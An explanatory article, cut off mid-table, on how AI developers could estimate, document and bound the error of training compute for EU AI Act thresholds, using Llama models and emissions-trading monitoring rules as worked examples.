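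The formula fails for several kinds of training. Mixture-of-experts models activate only some of their parameters for each token, so Erben and colleagues count only the active ones. For a model with 600 billion parameters that activates 40 billion per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the correct result is $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give $5.4 \times 10^{25}$, wrongly placing the model above the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold.

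Long texts are another difficulty. The formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the text, and the work this takes grows with the length of the text. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, includes it in the operations per token:

$6P + 12 \times n \times w \times s$

Here $n$ is the number of layers in the model, $w$ its width (the number of values that represent each token) and $s$ the length of the sequence in tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Attention adds about 8% to the $6P$ at 8,192 tokens, the length Meta used for most of the model's training, and about 134% at 131,072 tokens.

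The Commission treats the compute used by attention as negligible if a model has far more parameters than a twelfth of its context length in tokens. This can't be right, since Llama, with 405 billion parameters, would meet the condition at almost any context length. The condition makes sense if "parameters" should read "width". For a context of 8,192 tokens, a twelfth is 683, far below Llama's width of 16,384. For 131,072 tokens, it is almost 11,000, which is too close to the width to treat attention as negligible.

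Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from the ones that score well, requires two counts. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about $2P$ operations, while training on it takes $6P$. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens and the developer trains it on a fifth of them. Generation takes $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and training takes $1.2 \times 10^{23}$, for a total of $3.2 \times 10^{23}$. Applying $6PD$ to the training tokens alone would miss more than 60% of this total, and applying it to all the generated tokens would give an estimate nearly twice as high as the total.

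The hardware-based method covers such work without a special formula if the work runs on chips the developer controls. However, it cannot separate different activities on the same chips. Erben and colleagues note that current tools can't measure utilisation separately for several processes on one chip. They still recommend the hardware-based method for regulation, partly because it is simple and reveals less about how the model works.

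### Measuring utilisation

Utilisation is usually the least certain input to the hardware-based formula, and the term has several meanings. Most developers train on graphics processing units (GPUs), and monitoring software often reports a "GPU utilisation" figure that can stay high while a chip waits for data from memory. A developer that put this figure into the formula could overstate its compute several times over.

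The most common measure in AI research is model FLOP utilisation (MFU). *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines MFU as the number of tokens processed per second, times the operations required per token, divided by the chips' peak performance. The training software can calculate MFU continuously. The operations per token are assumed rather than measured, so an error in that figure causes the same percentage error in MFU.

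Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA found such mistakes in practice. For one training job on 288 GPUs, the software reported an MFU of 54%, while the chips' own counters indicated 26%. The software had overestimated the size of the calculations in a mixture-of-experts model, which inflated the operation count about threefold. The corrected MFU was 18%, well below the counters' figure. In another case, the software had treated all layers of a hybrid model as the same type.

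Their alternative estimates utilisation by multiplying the share of clock cycles in which a chip's matrix-multiplication units are active by the chip's clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. In controlled tests, the estimate was usually within 2 percentage points of the true utilisation once corrected for padding (the zeros that chips add to fill out blocks of numbers). Without the correction, it was generally 1 to 2 points too high. Sampling the clock speed every 30 seconds instead of every second added less than a quarter of a point of error.

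Those figures are in percentage points, and the relative error is larger. At 25% utilisation, an error of 2 points changes the compute estimate by 8%. The researchers also compared counters with software figures for 608 production jobs on H100s in August and September 2025. The average difference was 6.2 points, about a quarter of the average MFU of 25%. The two agreed more closely for large jobs. In each size group from 768 GPUs upwards, the average difference was about 2% to 12% of the reported MFU.

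Counters also include operations that the Commission does not require developers to count. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. This recomputation can add a whole forward pass, raising the operations per parameter and token from six to eight. For a model that generates images and video, Pedersen and colleagues found an MFU of 26% but a counter reading of 34%, and recomputation explained nearly all of the difference. The lower figure is the relevant one under the EU guidelines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that utilisation based on all executed operations is easier to measure from outside, but that distinguishing it from MFU is very important for estimating the size of a training run.

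The MFU figure must also cover the same period as the hours. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), MFU during Beam's pre-training was 21% in steady operation but 18% when averaged over all training steps, because the system needed time to get back up to speed after restarts. Using the steady figure throughout would overstate compute by about 17%. Even the 18% applies only to time in which training steps were running, so a developer should not multiply it by hours that include complete stoppages. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in estimating emissions from AI training by multiplying the theoretical training time by a factor for restarts, debugging and warm-up.

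Meta says in the Llama 3 paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that throughput varied by 1–2% over the day because higher midday temperatures affected the chips' speed. This variation averages out over several weeks, unless the developer measures throughput only at night.

The following table lists the inputs to both formulas. The errors without a specific measurement behind them are rough judgements.

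| Input | How the developer knows it | How far it can be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of chips | Scheduler logs | Almost exact if the chips do nothing else |
| Time | Scheduler logs | A few per cent for idle time; more if the logs cover other models |
| Peak performance | Data sheet and number format | Almost exact, or a factor of two |
| Utilisation | Training software or hardware counters | 2–12% in the comparison of large jobs; up to threefold with a wrong formula |
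| Parameters | Training configuration | Almost exact, or a factor of ten or more if inactive ones are included |
| Tokens | Data records | Small for pre-training; larger for reinforcement learning with discarded answers |
| Operations per parameter and token | Calculation from the architecture | Under 10% for most large models on short texts; over 100% on very long ones |

### How the errors combine

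Small, independent errors in a product combine like those of a fuel meter and its drift, as the square root of the sum of their squares:

$u_C = \sqrt{u_N^2 + u_L^2 + u_H^2 + u_U^2}$

Each $u$ is the percentage uncertainty of one input, with all inputs at the same confidence level (95% in the MRR). Suppose a developer knows the number of chips to within 1%, the time to within 3%, the peak performance to within 2% and the utilisation to within 10%. The combined uncertainty is 10.7%, barely more than the 10% for utilisation alone. Halving the uncertainty of the time would reduce it only to 10.4%, while halving the uncertainty of the utilisation would reduce it to 6.2%. A developer that wants a better estimate should therefore start with utilisation.

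The formula does not account for outright mistakes. If someone uses the 8-bit peak for 16-bit training, the compute estimate is twice as high as it should be, and a stated error of ±10.7% is wrong. A developer has to rule out such mistakes by checking its assumptions before it calculates a percentage.

Errors that several figures share do not cancel out when the figures are added, as with a weighbridge that always reads low. If a developer overestimates utilisation by 10% in every stage of a training run because its software contains a wrong formula, the estimate of total compute is also 10% too high. Dividing the run into more stages would not help, and neither would averaging readings from thousands of chips that all count the same padding.

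If a developer estimates the training compute of successive models with the same optimistic or pessimistic assumption, its record will likewise look consistent without being accurate. It makes sense to correct a known bias first and then state the remaining uncertainty, for example as "$4.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP ± 10% at 95% confidence", with a list of the assumptions the percentage does not cover.

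### Model H

One of the European Commission's own examples shows how much a single assumption can matter. "Model H" is an unnamed language model with one billion parameters that took 370,000 hours of H100 time to train. The Commission assumes a utilisation of 50%:

$370{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5 \approx 6.6 \times 10^{23}$

The Commission's guidelines give $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, based on a utilisation of 50%. At 35%, the result is $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is 30% lower. Both utilisations are within the 20–60% that Erben and colleagues consider typical for language models, but switching from one to the other changes the estimate by the entire 30% margin that the Commission allows. At 25%, the average in the NVIDIA comparison, the result would be half the Commission's figure.

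The architecture-based method gives at most about a tenth of the hardware-based figure. The details of Model H match Meta's *Llama-3.2-1B*, whose model card (the fact sheet published with a model) also lists 370,000 H100 hours. The model has 1.23 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on up to 9 trillion tokens, so $6PD$ gives at most about $6.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The two methods would agree only if utilisation were about 5%.

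Part of the explanation may be that Meta trained the model in an unusual way, by cutting down a larger model and using the outputs of two bigger ones as training targets. The hours may include work that $6PD$ leaves out, but the model card does not give enough detail to tell.

The Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model, $10^{23}$ FLOP, falls between the two estimates. The discrepancy also helps explain why Model H appears to have used almost nine times as much compute as a larger model with 3.8 billion parameters. The Commission estimated Model H's compute from its hardware and the larger model's from its architecture, so the ratio reflects the difference in methods as much as the difference between the models.

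### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is no longer an advanced model, but Meta published unusually detailed figures for it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, so the architecture-based estimate is

$6 \times 405 \times 10^9 \times 15.6 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$

For the hardware-based estimate, Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100 hours. The notes by aarnphm put utilisation at 38–43%. At 40%, the result is

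$30.84 \times 10^6 \times 3{,}600 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \approx 4.4 \times 10^{25}$

This is about 16% higher than the architecture-based estimate, partly because of attention. Erben and colleagues report a more detailed calculation that accounts for sequence lengths, including the roughly 5% of training on texts of about 131,000 tokens. It gives $4.06 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which closes a little under half the gap.

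This correction depends on how attention is counted, and the EU guidelines do not specify which method to use. NVIDIA's benchmark for the same model assumes $2.17 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than $6P$ per token. That is close to the result of the *CCL-Bench* formula, which counts attention between every pair of tokens. With 5% of the tokens in long sequences, the formula would put the whole run at about $4.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. But in models like Llama, each token attends only to the ones before it, which halves the necessary attention work and brings the total to about $4.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, in line with the detailed calculation. Meta also prevented attention between separate documents in the same sequence, which would reduce the figure further.

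The remaining gap of about 8% would disappear if utilisation had averaged 37% over all the hours on the model card. That is plausible, since published utilisation figures tend to describe normal operation and the hours may include interruptions or later stages of training. Hardware failures alone probably don't account for the gap, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures reduced Llama 3's MFU by only about 1%.

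An outsider could have made a larger error than any of this by choosing the wrong number of GPU hours, even with correct arithmetic. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that the 405B model took 39.3 million GPU hours, but according to the model card this was the total for three models of different sizes. At 40% utilisation, that total would give $5.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Notebookcheck also mentioned 54 days of pre-training. On 16,384 chips, that is only 21.2 million GPU hours, or $3.0 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so the 54 days probably cover only part of the run.

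### When the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues suggest using agreement between the two methods as a check on developers' figures, and recommend the harmonic mean of the two estimates as the final value. In their 23 comparisons, the estimates differed by an average factor of 1.4 (± 0.68) for models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. They also cite earlier work in which the methods typically agreed to within a factor of two even when researchers had to guess some inputs.

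When two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the gap is close to the limit of the Commission's margin. If a developer reports the higher estimate, the lower one is 29% below it, just inside the margin, but if it reports the lower estimate, the higher one is 40% above it, which is outside the margin.

A more basic problem is that the methods are often not independent. A developer usually calculates MFU from the number of tokens and the assumed operations per token. Over a whole training run, with $6P$ operations per token, this means

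$U = \dfrac{6 \times P \times D}{N \times L \times H}$

Putting this $U$ into the hardware-based formula cancels the number of chips, the time and the peak performance, leaving $6PD$. The two methods then agree by definition, even if the number of chips is wrong or the model needs twice as many operations per token as the developer assumes. The two results for Llama can therefore differ only because the 40% is not an average over exactly the same hours or was not calculated with exactly the same formula.

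The check is more informative if utilisation comes from hardware counters, as long as the developer corrects for recomputation and padding. In NVIDIA's 288-GPU job, a comparison based on MFU would have matched an operation count that was three times too high, but the mistake was visible in the counter data.

Erben and colleagues suggest energy consumption as a further comparison. It is also independent of the token count, but is a rougher guide. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* predicts that power rises linearly with MFU only when calculation speed is the bottleneck, not when chips are waiting for data from memory.

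Even when the measurements are independent, comparing them is useful only if the permitted difference is fairly small. Erben and colleagues give a difference of more than a factor of ten as an example of an implausible result that would be evidence of non-compliance. The two estimates for Llama 3.2 1B differ by a factor of 9.9, so they would narrowly pass. Their harmonic mean is $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which neither method supports.

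## Writing a monitoring plan for a training run

No AI developer has to write a compute monitoring plan, and nobody appears to have published one. The nearest equivalent is a list of documents that Erben and colleagues think developers should keep for regulators. A regulator could build a fuller plan by combining that list with the Commission's rules on what to count and the required contents of an emissions plan. As in an emissions plan, the developer first has to decide what falls inside the monitoring boundary, because that choice can change the total far more than any measurement error.

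### What counts as training compute

The European Commission's general rule is that a developer should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This rule applies to cumulative compute, which is used to determine whether a model exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. For models outside the systemic-risk class, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. A developer can therefore have two correct totals for one model, and should state in the plan which one it is calculating.

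Erben and colleagues call their own approach "inclusionary-by-default". In doubtful cases, a developer asks whether the computation directly updates the final model's parameters, and whether it creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts. The two sets of rules agree on most activities but not all:

| Activity | Commission guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
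| --- | --- | --- |
| Updating the model's parameters | Count | Count |
| Generating answers for reinforcement learning | Count, under the general rule | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | May leave out | Leave out |
| Merging separately trained models | Count the training of all the merged weights | Count, but a shared base model only once |
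| Building on existing weights | Count the training of those weights | Count only the largest of the models used |
| Training the parent model in distillation | May leave out | Leave out, but count running the parent |
| Training a reward model | May leave out | Leave out, unless the two models train each other |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | May leave out | Leave out |
| Failed experiments | May leave out | Leave out |

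(In distillation, a model learns to imitate a "parent" model. A reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning, and red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave.)

The Commission and Erben and colleagues disagree most clearly over synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission wants the compute for all 100 counted, since the developer had to generate them all to find those 10. Erben and colleagues would count none of it. They argue that such data resembles human-written text, that an auditor could hardly tell which model produced it, and that companies making their own data should not fare worse than those buying it. But they concede that Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation as part of cumulative compute, so a plan under the Act would have to follow the Commission here.

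The rules on existing weights can produce totals that differ by more. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. The total is at least $10^{26}$ FLOP under the Commission's rule, but starts at $10^{25}$ FLOP under the rule Erben and colleagues prefer. They admit that developers could exploit their rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

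The unit of measurement can also cause problems. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the number format, and Erben and colleagues agree in principle. But for BitNet, an experimental type of model with extremely simple weights, they suggest that the usual factor of 6 in $6PD$ could fall to as little as 0.16. They get this figure by comparing the energy the operations use rather than by counting them. A developer that used 0.16 would report about one thirty-eighth of the usual total.

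The exclusions are also optional, because the Commission says only that developers "need not" count these activities. Two honest developers could therefore report different totals for identical training runs. The plan can prevent this only if the developer decides in advance whether to count each activity.

### Boundary choices in a fictitious model

Suppose a developer plans a language model with four compute components. The figures are invented, and the errors are at 95% confidence:

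| Compute component | Expected compute (FLOP) | Expected error | Error in FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | $3.0 \times 10^{25}$ | ±5% | $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Reinforcement learning | $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ | ±20% | $2.0 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Synthetic data | $4 \times 10^{24}$ | ±30% | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Fine-tuning | $2 \times 10^{23}$ | ±50% | $1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Total | $4.42 \times 10^{25}$ | ±6% | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ |

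The error of the total assumes that the four errors are independent. If they all went in the same direction, it would be 11%.

Several plausible boundary choices would change the total by more than 6%:

| Boundary choice | Total (FLOP) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the Commission guidelines | $4.42 \times 10^{25}$ | |
| Count only the synthetic samples used for training (one in ten) | $4.06 \times 10^{25}$ | −8% |
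| Leave out synthetic data altogether | $4.02 \times 10^{25}$ | −9% |
| Treat the pre-trained model as an existing product and leave it out | $1.42 \times 10^{25}$ | −68% |
| Add experiments, in the same proportion as for the BLOOM model | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ | +170% |

The last row uses a finding from carbon accounting. In *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, Amazon researchers Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues report that the final training run caused only 37% of project emissions for the language model BLOOM, about 50% for OLMo, another language model, and 4% for Moshi, a speech model that a new laboratory built from scratch. Failed runs, evaluations and other research caused the rest. The researchers attribute the differences to novelty, since familiar designs need fewer preliminary experiments. Emissions are only a rough guide to FLOP, but a boundary that included all research could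 multiply the total by two to 25.

None of the reductions in the table would take this model below $10^{25}$ FLOP. For a smaller model with the same proportions and a total of $1.05 \times 10^{25}$, leaving out synthetic data would lower the total to $9.5 \times 10^{24}$ and remove the presumption of high-impact capabilities. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data, so the developer could perhaps lower its total without breaking a rule by putting its data online. Competitors could then use the data too, which would be a serious drawback for the developer. Still, the plan should fix the date on which data has to be public to qualify, for example the day the model first trains on it.

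The plan also needs a rule for when training ends, because many models keep receiving updates after release. Bashir and colleagues find no standard on whether each update creates a new model or adds to the old one. The Commission expects developers to track compute for the rest of a model's life, which suggests adding the compute from updates to the original total. If the fictitious developer used another $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP on reinforcement learning after release, the total would rise by 11%.

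### Ranking the components

The emissions rules classify source streams as major, minor or de-minimis by their share of total emissions. The rules also use fixed amounts in tonnes, which have no equivalent for compute, but the percentages are easy to apply. Fine-tuning, at 0.5% of total compute, is below the 2% limit and would be de-minimis. Synthetic data, at 9.0%, is just below the 10% limit and would be minor. Pre-training (68%) and reinforcement learning (23%) would both be major.

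Size is a poor guide to where the developer should improve its measurements, however. Reinforcement learning uses a third as much compute as pre-training but contributes the largest error in FLOP. Synthetic data is a minor component, yet its error is almost as large as that of pre-training. A developer that worked down the list by size would start in the wrong place:

| Improvement | Error of the total |
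| --- | --- |
| None | 6.3% |
| Halve the error for pre-training | 5.5% |
| Halve the error for reinforcement learning | 4.9% |
| Halve the error for synthetic data | 5.8% |
| Halve the error for fine-tuning | 6.3% |

Sorting by size works better for emissions because most industrial meters are accurate to within a few per cent, so the largest stream usually has the largest error in tonnes. The errors of the four compute components range from 5% to 50%. It would therefore make sense to list each component's error in FLOP as well as its size in the plan, and to look for improvements where that error is largest.

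Erben and colleagues propose a much looser size limit than those in emissions trading. A developer could leave activities out of detailed tracking if together they use less than 20% of the compute, unless the authority asks about them. In the fictitious model, the developer could leave out both synthetic data and fine-tuning. They chose 20% because the two estimation methods typically still differ from their average by about that much. Bashir and colleagues note that the international standard for life-cycle assessment typically allows exclusions of only about 1%, with a justification.

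A limit of 20% seems too high for current models. DeepSeek-R1 used about that share of its compute after pre-training, so the stage that gave the model its reasoning ability might narrowly have escaped detailed tracking. But no percentage limit would catch every important stage. For Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, Erben and colleagues estimate that a stage of training on human-style preferences took about $5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the original model's training compute, but the model's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. The developer should at least name such stages in the plan, even if a cautious estimate of their compute is enough.

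### The contents of the plan

Most items in an emissions plan have a fairly natural counterpart:

| Item | What the developer would write | Emissions rule it copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary | Activities counted and left out, existing weights used, and a diagram | Description of the installation (Annex I) |
| Compute components | The four components, with their expected size and class | List and classification of source streams (Annex I, Article 19) |
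| Method and data source | A formula for each component and the origin of every number in it | Calculation formulae and data sources (Annex I) |
| Expected error | A percentage at 95% confidence, with the assumptions behind it | Uncertainty assessment (Articles 12 and 28) |
| Data flow | The path from logs and token counts to the total | Data flow activities (Article 58) |
| Controls | A risk assessment and the checks that follow from it | Control system (Articles 12 and 59) |
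| Responsible posts | Who labels jobs, who calculates and who checks | Assignment of responsibilities (Annex I) |
| Missing logs | Substitute sources, then a cautious estimate | Procedure for data gaps |
| Records | Logs, versions of the plan and the reasons for choosing the method | Record-keeping (Annex IX) |

The list by Erben and colleagues covers the chips allocated to each training phase, their utilisation, the estimation method and its assumptions, the duration of training and the model's architecture. They also want a formula for each phase, linked to the supporting documents. These items overlap with the first four rows and part of the last. A regulator could use these documents to repeat the calculation, but would not learn how the developer had prevented mistakes in the underlying logs.

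*Annex I Minimum content of the monitoring plan*, Better Regulation's copy of the rule in force since January 2025, requires a description of the plant that shows there are no data gaps or double counting. For compute, the ban on double counting should apply within one model's total. If a developer merges two models that share a base model, it should count the base model's compute once. But if it trains two separate models on the same synthetic data, it would presumably count the compute used to generate the data in full for each, because the threshold applies to each model separately. Carbon accounting is stricter because it adds up results across companies. Bashir and colleagues point out that if every company using Meta's Llama 3 reported the emissions from training it, the same tonnes would be counted thousands of times.

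The fictitious developer could use a different method for each component:

- **Pre-training:** it multiplies the tokens in its data records by the operations per token, and checks the result against the chips' own counters.
- **Reinforcement learning:** it uses the counters, on chips reserved for this work so that the readings cover nothing else.
- **Synthetic data:** it multiplies all generated tokens, including discarded ones, by two operations per active parameter of the model that generated them.
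- **Fine-tuning:** it adjusts the $6PD$ formula for frozen parameters, meaning those that stay fixed. According to Erben and colleagues, a frozen parameter needs about four operations per token instead of six. If the developer trains only 10 billion of 100 billion parameters, the unadjusted formula gives a result 43% too high.

If the developer buys synthetic data from another company's model, it may not know the model's size or what chips it runs on. It could ask the supplier for a FLOP figure as evidence, as an operator does when it relies on a fuel supplier's meter. Otherwise it would have to err on the side of assuming a large model.

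A developer that estimates a component by two methods must also decide in advance how to combine the results. Erben and colleagues recommend the geometric mean in their main text but the harmonic mean in their annex. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the two means differ by only 1.4%, but the plan should still specify which to use so that the developer can't pick the lower figure afterwards.

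### Labelling jobs and checking the data

Most errors in the boundary would probably arise on the developer's cluster, where hundreds of people may start jobs for several models. The developer needs a rule for assigning each job to a component. It could adapt the procedure from the European Commission's example of a plant that burns waste, whose staff check each delivery at the gate:

1. An engineer who requests chips labels the job with a model and a compute component, or with one of the permitted exclusions. The scheduler rejects jobs without a label.
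2. Each week, the compute accounting officer compares a sample of labels with what the jobs actually did. In case of doubt, the job counts.
3. If an activity fits none of the components, it counts provisionally and goes on a list that the developer sends to the authority at agreed intervals.
4. If the developer later uses the results of an excluded job to train the model, the officer changes the label and adds the compute.

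The last step matters because an activity can lose its exemption. The Commission exempts only "purely diagnostic" work. Suppose the developer red-teams its model and saves the 50,000 prompts that made it misbehave. If the developer then trains the model on those prompts, they become private synthetic data, and the compute used to generate them counts toward the total.

Article 59 of the MRR requires written control procedures on seven subjects, which European Commission guidance lists, and several are directly relevant to compute. Quality assurance of measuring equipment could mean running a test job with a known number of operations and comparing that number with the counters' reading. Control of outsourced processes would cover cloud providers and data suppliers. Segregation of duties means that no one should check a figure they produced themselves, and a developer might go further by not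 letting the team whose release date depends on the result do the calculation.

The risk assessment would work as it does for a plant. A wrong operation count in the training software would be a high risk, since NVIDIA's researchers found a count about three times too high. Mislabelled jobs might be a medium risk. The plan would assign checks to posts, such as "head of training infrastructure", rather than to named people.

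### Missing logs

Logs of a training run will almost certainly have gaps. Erben and colleagues note that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes. They therefore suggest that regulators accept aggregates, such as average utilisation and total running time, instead of logs for each chip. The developer could report the aggregates and keep the detailed logs for inspection.

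Better Regulation's *Article 12 Data gaps* reproduces a useful model from the EU's related rules on the free allocation of allowances. If an operator temporarily cannot follow its approved method, it uses an alternative data source already listed in its plan. If the plan lists none, it uses the most accurate alternative available or a conservative estimate.

Suppose pre-training takes 100 days, at $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP a day and an average utilisation of 40%, and the developer loses four days of utilisation data. The best substitute is the number of tokens the model processed in those days, which the developer can work out from the versions of the model saved before and after the gap. If it has no token count either, it could assume the highest utilisation of any other day. If that was 44%, the estimate for the four days would be $1.32 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP instead of $1.2 \times 10^{24}$,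 which adds 0.3% to the model's total. Assuming that the chips ran at full theoretical speed would add 4%, which would give a developer close to a threshold a good reason to keep backups.

When the chips split their work between number formats and the logs don't record how much was done in each, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak performance for the smallest format. This is also a cautious choice, because it is likely to overstate compute.

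### What the developer may change alone

Article 12 of the European Commission's regulation separates the plan from the written procedures. A sensible dividing line for compute is whether a change could noticeably alter the total. On that basis, the authority would approve:

- the boundary, including the rule that doubtful jobs count;
- the list of components and the formula for each;
- fixed values, such as each chip's peak performance and the operations per token;
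- the data sources and the expected errors;
- the order of substitutes for missing logs.

The developer could decide on its own to change labelling details, the schedule for testing counters, the backup system and staff training, as long as they still matched the plan's summaries. It would record the number of chips in use and the tokens processed each day without amending the plan, because these are readings, like the weight of a coal delivery.

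By default, the MRR leaves the estimation of missing emissions data to written procedures. For a training run, the authority should approve at least the order in which substitutes for missing data are used, because a poor estimate for a model near a threshold could determine whether the extra duties apply.

Better Regulation's *Annex IX Minimum data and information to be retained* requires operators to keep the approved plan, its updates and the documents that justify their choice of method. The European Commission also recommends a logbook of minor changes. AI developers already use similar version-control systems for their software, so record-keeping is probably one of the easiest requirements for them to meet.

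### The trade-secret objection

Developers would probably object that a plan this detailed reveals how they build their models. A competitor who read the fictitious developer's plan would learn the model's size, the amount of training data and the decision to spend more than a fifth of the compute on reinforcement learning. This information would be more sensitive than the contents of an emissions plan, because a compute plan may describe a product months before its release, while an emissions plan usually describes a plant already in plain view.

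One legal safeguard for a monitoring plan is Article 78 of the AI Act, which the European Commission cites in its guidelines and which obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. That should stop officials from passing the plan on, but it does not prevent theft, and every additional copy gives hackers another target.

A developer that wanted to disclose less could use the hardware-based method for all four components and leave parameters and tokens out of the plan. Erben and colleagues consider utilisation rates typically less sensitive than a model's architecture or dataset size. But the developer would have to reserve separate chips for each component, which may slow training, and the authority would have no second estimate to check against. The developer could also give each component's class instead of its size, but the authority could not then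 work out which component contributed the most error.

A third possibility is to keep the sensitive numbers in a written procedure that never leaves the developer's premises, where inspectors could read it. But the developer could change a number after approval. To guard against this, the developer could give the authority a cryptographic hash of the document, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. An inspector could later recalculate the code and check whether it matched.

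The boundary is the hardest part of the plan to withhold from the authority, which cannot judge a compute total without knowing which activities it includes. Standard categories would help, because a developer could tick "private synthetic data, including discarded samples" without explaining how it makes the data or what the data is for.

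## Setting accuracy requirements for training compute

A compute monitoring plan would state the expected error in a model's total training compute, and the regulator has to decide how large an error to accept. The EU ETS requires larger plants to measure more accurately because each tonne of emissions has a price, so the same percentage error costs more at a large plant. The AI Act sets no price on a FLOP, and an error matters only if it puts the model on the wrong side of a threshold. Whether it does depends on how close the model is to the threshold.

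### The doubtful range around a threshold

The European Commission defines its 30% margin as a share of the reported estimate. If a developer reports $R$ FLOP with a margin of $m$, the true total should be between $R(1-m)$ and $R(1+m)$. The model's status is open if $10^{25}$ lies within that range, which happens when

$\dfrac{10^{25}}{1+m} < R < \dfrac{10^{25}}{1-m}$

| Margin | Lowest doubtful report (FLOP) | Highest doubtful report (FLOP) |
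| --- | --- | --- |
| ±30% | $7.7 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.43 \times 10^{25}$ |
| ±20% | $8.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.25 \times 10^{25}$ |
| ±10% | $9.1 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.11 \times 10^{25}$ |
| ±5% | $9.5 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.05 \times 10^{25}$ |

Outside this range, a more precise figure would not change the model's status. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The model would be below the threshold only if that estimate were 50 times too high.

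Probably only a few models are in the doubtful range at any time. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with an estimated $10^{25}$ FLOP or more. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale up to the size of Grok 4, a range as wide as the doubtful range would contain about five of them at ±30% and about one at ±5%. The true numbers may be higher, since smaller models tend to be more common.

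The reporting format also limits precision. The Commission asks for two significant figures, so a developer whose estimate is $1.04 \times 10^{25}$ reports $1.0 \times 10^{25}$, and a reader cannot tell whether the model exceeds the threshold. Just above $10^{25}$, rounding can change the figure by up to 5%. A regulator that wanted accuracy of ±5% would have to ask for three significant figures.

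### How sure the developer has to be

The doubtful range also depends on the confidence level, which is 95% in the MRR but left to the developer's "best judgement" in the guidelines. A developer could therefore understand the 30% in several ways. It might use a 90% interval, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* does for estimates of developers' computing capacity. It might use one standard deviation, or simply think it more likely than not that the error is below 30%. If errors follow a normal distribution, these readings compare as follows:

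| Confidence that the error is below 30% | Equivalent margin at 95% | Doubtful reports (FLOP) | Chance that a model estimated at $9 \times 10^{24}$ exceeds $10^{25}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | ±30% | $7.7 \times 10^{24}$ to $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ | 23% |
| 90% | ±36% | $7.4 \times 10^{24}$ to $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 27% |
| 68% (one standard deviation) | ±59% | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ to $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ | 36% |
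| 50% (barely more likely than not) | ±87% | $5.3 \times 10^{24}$ to $7.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 40% |

The last row is only a rough guide, because a normal distribution is unrealistic for errors that large. Still, two estimates could fit the same wording in the guidelines even if one is almost three times as uncertain as the other.

The last column matters because the European Commission says a developer may have to notify it early if the model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold. The guidelines do not specify whether a 23% or 40% chance is enough, and their practical instructions depend only on the estimate.

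Errors in compute estimates can also be uneven. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, the true total might be 50% lower or 100% higher. The MRR's definition of uncertainty allows for an uneven range, and a compute rule could allow for one by stating the margin as a factor, such as 1.3.

To check whether developers' 95% ranges for training compute are realistic, a regulator would have to compare the ranges for many models with the final totals. Suppose that developers state such a range for each of 33 models before training. If the ranges are realistic, one or two totals should fall outside them, and the chance of five or more doing so is only about 2%. Five or more would therefore suggest that developers are too confident.

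Some of the error in compute estimates made before training comes from changes of plan rather than measurement. It would therefore make sense to accept a wide margin of error for the plan and require a narrower one afterwards. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify the authority when they commit chips to the run, when training ends and when the model is final. Each notification could have its own margin.

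### Stricter margins for larger models

The most direct copy of the EU ETS would set the margin by model size. Suppose the regulator requires ±30% below $10^{25}$ FLOP, ±15% from there to $10^{26}$, and ±5% above that, all at 95% confidence. The following table applies these invented tiers to six invented models:

| Best estimate (FLOP) | Required margin | Range for the true total (FLOP) | Above $10^{25}$? |
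| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3 \times 10^{24}$ | ±30% | $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ to $3.9 \times 10^{24}$ | No |
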